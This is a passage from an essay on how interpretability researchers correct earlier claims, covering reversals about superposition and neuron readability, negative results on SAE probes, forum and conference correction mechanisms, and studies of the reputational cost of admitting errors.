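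These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, but someone who looked only at the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The figures also depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes, and Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise.

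Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit that the 2020 article used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in a hidden form for later neurons to recover. In the essay, Cammarata, one of the original authors, reverses that interpretation, saying that no later neuron reads the combination and that this was the only such circuit they ever saw. The low scores from 2023 raise a different issue because they came from other models and weaker tools. They could be accurate for those models and still give a poor picture of newer ones.

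In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers found that most neurons had one dominant function, but conceded that some mix unrelated functions.

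inneratom-ai (2026) soon complicated the first result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointing out that Goodfire had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which would be a lot to read even if every neuron were clear. The 90 per cent figure has not yet been tested in this way, but inneratom-ai plans to do so.

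Anthropic's contribution looks at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same list of numbers to the model's activations, multiplied by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap describe one that helps the model produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although this neuron's inputs mix computing and scripture, its output does the same simple job in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

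Shone and Dunlap list the papers behind the older view, including the 2020 article and Anthropic's 2023 study. Their result is compatible with the original observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it weakens the inference that neurons are therefore unreadable.

Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a baseline that had also been a problem for SAEs. The new findings also may not apply to every part of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of activations that layers pass along, even if neurons don't have it. The probing experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues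 and by Google DeepMind used SAEs trained on the residual stream, so an absence of superposition in neurons would not by itself make those SAEs unnecessary.

All of these revisions appeared as new publications on other sites. Without a note on the 2020 article, someone who starts there may not learn that one of its authors has changed his mind about its main example. Readers can propose a note on GitHub, but it is unclear who would approve it, because Distill, which published the article, went on hiatus in 2021.

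## What encourages researchers to correct themselves, and what discourages them

Researchers usually get more credit for a new result than for a note on an old page, even when the new result is negative. After Google DeepMind's team reported in March 2025 that SAE probes had done worse than linear probes, a LessWrong moderator "curated" the post, featuring it on the site and emailing it to subscribers. The moderator liked that Smith and colleagues had reported negative results, explained how these had changed the team's plans, and seemed well calibrated about how far to change their minds. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, moderators curate about three posts a week, and in January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers, more than half of whom typically opened the email. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, also accepted the SAE probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues,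 although it overturned their own earlier conclusion.

Both rewards went to new publications. The note that Kantamneni and colleagues added to their old forum post was at least as useful to people reading that post, but researchers can't list such a note on a CV.

Negative results don't always get much attention. A commenter under Google DeepMind's post recalled a 2023 project in which tests of simple baselines showed that linear probes classify well but mostly pick up accidental patterns. The results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have helped.

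### Edits are cheap, but few readers see them

An author on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum can fix a post in minutes without asking an editor. Finding the error is harder, and readers often do it. People who reuse code need it to work, so they have a reason to look for bugs like the one in Bloom's GPT-2 Small SAEs.

Correcting a claim in a comment takes even less effort. Marks had co-written a paper that used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions from their biographies. In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also did well on this task. Marks was therefore less confident that the SAE method would work on harder problems, but still thought the argument for it was sound. The revision is candid, but readers of the original paper are unlikely to find it under another team's post.

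The forums give authors little guidance. The FAQ has no rule on how to correct or withdraw a post, and mentions stored revisions only as a way to recover lost drafts. When moderators fix a post's formatting or bad typos, they usually leave a comment to say so. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, authors can retract a comment. According to *Why I will not be participating in the draft amnesty*, they can also edit a post or move it back to their drafts, but moving it to drafts hides it from the public instead of marking it as wrong.

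Authors on LessWrong can also remove criticism by deleting comments on their own posts. This requires 50 karma, the points that users earn from votes, for personal posts and 2,000 for posts on the front page. Authors who meet the threshold can also delete a whole thread "without a trace", though a commenter on the FAQ mentions a public log of deletions.

A bigger obstacle is that most attention comes soon after publication. LessWrong ranks posts by age and votes, so editing an old post is unlikely to bring it back to the front page. Another commenter pointed out that late comments also get less attention, because most people look only at the top-scoring comments, which tend to be the early ones.

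Anthropic's January 2024 update listed new comments on only one paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study of SAEs on a one-layer model. The list would have helped people who follow the updates, but not someone who had read the paper in 2023, built on it and moved on.

### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong has a more systematic way of returning to old posts. Each year its members review posts from an earlier year, to check whether they still make sense once the excitement has worn off. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the review of 2024 posts, describes three stages:

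1. Members vote on posts, and those with at least two positive votes go forward.
2. For a month, members write reviews. A post needs at least one to reach the final vote.
3. Members vote again, after at least skimming the reviews.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. In this round, 94 people wrote reviews, according to *Voting results for the 2024 review*. Of the posts with a positive total, 196 had at least one review, and 50 went into the "Best of LessWrong" collection.

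The most useful part for corrections is that the site displays any critical review with at least 10 karma whenever it later features the post. New readers then see the objection next to the original claim, which they wouldn't if it appeared only in an ordinary follow-up paper.

The review is designed to find the best posts, so a false post that nobody votes for drops out without being reviewed. One commenter proposed an "anti-review" for posts that were popular but turned out to be wrong. Another pointed out that one review is enough to qualify a post for the final vote, so a critic who thinks the post is undeserving may prefer to say nothing. The announcement's author also doubts that corrections can be spread to people who have already absorbed a mistaken idea, and calls the attempt potentially "pretty hopeless".

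### Time and loyalty

Checking an old claim takes time that a researcher could spend on a new one. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a well-known older one only because the older one was badly tuned. The researcher thought the community would not value a paper about this, and never documented it outside Twitter. Marks likewise admitted to leaving views on how researchers choose applications in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages".

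Researchers also have a stake in their methods. Google DeepMind's team had put a lot of energy into SAEs, and a negative result threatened the value of its past work and tools. A junior researcher may hesitate to refute a method that a mentor is known for. Peer review can make this worse, since conferences sometimes assign a critical paper to reviewers with ties to the work it criticises. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is less common than indifference, where reviewers see little point in refuting a paper they don't care about. They base this partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

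Some researchers publish evidence against their own methods despite these pressures. Nanda co-wrote both of the main negative results on SAE probes, although his team had invested in the method. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, funded a critique of its own method, causal scrubbing. The method tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by replacing activations that should not matter if the explanation is right, then checking whether the model still performs as well. The critique, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, shows that a wrong explanation can pass when changes in the model's error cancel out. If the replacements lower the error by 0.2 on half of the inputs and raise it by 0.2 on the other half, the average doesn't change and the explanation looks perfect.

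### What happens to scientists who admit mistakes

Fear for their reputation is an obvious reason for researchers to keep quiet about their errors. No one seems to have published measurements of how often interpretability researchers correct their work, or of what happens to them when they do. Forums and laboratory websites have no retraction index for counting cases. Other sciences have such indexes, and the evidence from those sciences is fairly encouraging.

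*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) used the Web of Science, a citation database, to study how a retraction affects citations to an author's earlier papers. The researchers matched each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had almost the same citation history up to the retraction. Their main analysis covered 667 retracted papers and 45,039 unretracted earlier papers by the same authors.

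When someone else reported the error that led to a retraction, the authors' earlier papers each lost an average of 6.9 per cent of their yearly citations, and 12.5 per cent after five or more years. A typical author had about 26 earlier papers, each losing 0.091 citations a year. Together they lost roughly 2.4 a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper itself lost. When the authors reported the error themselves, their earlier work showed no statistically significant loss, though the retracted paper fared equally badly.

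Lu and colleagues point out that authors may be more willing to report errors that are innocent or easy to explain, so honesty may not be the only factor. Only 312 of the 1,423 retractions in the database (22 per cent) were self-reported.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared scientists who had a retraction with similar scientists who had none. Citations to the first group's earlier articles fell by 10 per cent on average, which is consistent with readers concluding that the earlier work was weaker than they had thought. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for others after fraud or misconduct, but not after honest mistakes.

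Retractions are rare in interpretability, so an experiment on failed replications may be closer to the field's usual situation than research on retractions. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a finding. Some participants imagined this about their own finding, and others about someone else's. The original scientist then either wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or maintained that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, where 5 was worst.

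| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits error | Scientist does not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |

Participants expected others to judge them more harshly than they judged other people. They also thought better of colleagues who admitted an error, but did not expect an admission to help their own reputation (the difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant). If the same is true of interpretability researchers, some of them are keeping quiet about their errors without good reason.

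The experiment is limited because its scenarios were hypothetical and its participants were scientists who had volunteered for a survey about replication, mostly through psychology channels. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also cites research suggesting that the fear of a failed replication may be justified. Both findings could be true, since a failed replication might hurt a scientist's reputation and denying the failure might hurt it more.

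Concern for their reputation discourages scientists less if they have an easy way to share doubts about their own work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. A survey for the project suggested that such doubts are common among researchers but rarely become public. Interpretability has no equivalent project, though informal updates from Google DeepMind and Anthropic could serve the same purpose.

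Admitting an error may do little to reduce the original claim's influence. According to *Self-correction in science*, retraction cuts a paper's citations to less than half, while a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. Earlier studies cited by Lu and colleagues suggest that at least half of the new citations to retracted papers still accept the original claim. Interpretability researchers mostly publish reversals without retracting anything, so their old claims may continue to be cited and accepted almost as before.

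### Does informal publishing help?

Posts and lab updates make correction faster, but they may also encourage researchers to publish weaker claims. An exchange under Google DeepMind's post illustrates both effects. The team had proposed a new training penalty to remove latents that fire very often and are hard to interpret. A reader objected that these latents might represent something real, in which case splitting them up could improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model.

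One author replied that this was "pretty plausible". The team had released the idea for others to build on, not as a proven improvement, and would probably have checked it more if it had been continuing its SAE work. The author could concede the point easily because the team had claimed so little. A journal might never have published the idea, and readers would have missed something possibly useful. But the team no longer had a strong reason to do the missing check, which left it to whoever wanted to use the penalty.

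Schaeffer and colleagues worry more about informal criticism than about informal results. They argue that no independent expert checks critiques on blogs and social media, that an author's following can matter more than the argument, and that the posts may disappear. Researchers with a flawed paper can also point out that it passed peer review and the critiques did not, then wait for people to lose interest. Peer review gives them less of an advantage in interpretability, where the original claim is often an unreviewed post as well. Poor visibility is still a problem. Nakkiran's critique in Distill's discussion of adversarial examples had expert readers and a permanent place online, yet it has about 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it discusses.

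### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want machine-learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. The largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no established way to attach an erratum, leaving corrections to the authors. Under the proposal, reviewers would judge critiques by separate criteria, the criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. Researchers could also submit critiques of their own work and get a publication for a correction, which they don't get for adding a note to an old page.

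One objection to the track is that good critiques already get into the main programme, and one has won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers still have a harder time with reviewers. Another objection is that the track would attract nit-picking and personal attacks, which they hope to limit by rejecting trivial complaints and requiring a constructive tone.

Refutations can also be wrong. One group challenged a defence against adversarial examples, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict standards and perhaps several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. That seems sensible, but it would lose much of the speed that makes informal correction attractive.

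NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published the proposal in 2025 and discussed it in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. No major conference seems to have adopted it. The closest equivalent is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which the organisers announced in *MLRC 2026*. They promise to value failed reproductions as much as successful ones, and welcome studies that test whether a claim holds in new settings.

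NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the reproducibility track as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and do not appear in the conference proceedings. They must also be about work published at top machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025. That includes the SAE probing paper but excludes claims that appeared only on Anthropic's website or the Alignment Forum.

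Checking papers is getting easier. In July and August 2026, volunteers in *Reproducing ICML 2026* used AI coding agents to test that year's ICML papers claim by claim, and published logs of what the agents found. The organisers offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, and an automated judge checked the logs. Such efforts could catch many bugs and miscalculations, but they are less likely to catch a weak comparison. For example, an agent that faithfully reran the first SAE probing post would probably just have confirmed its win rates.
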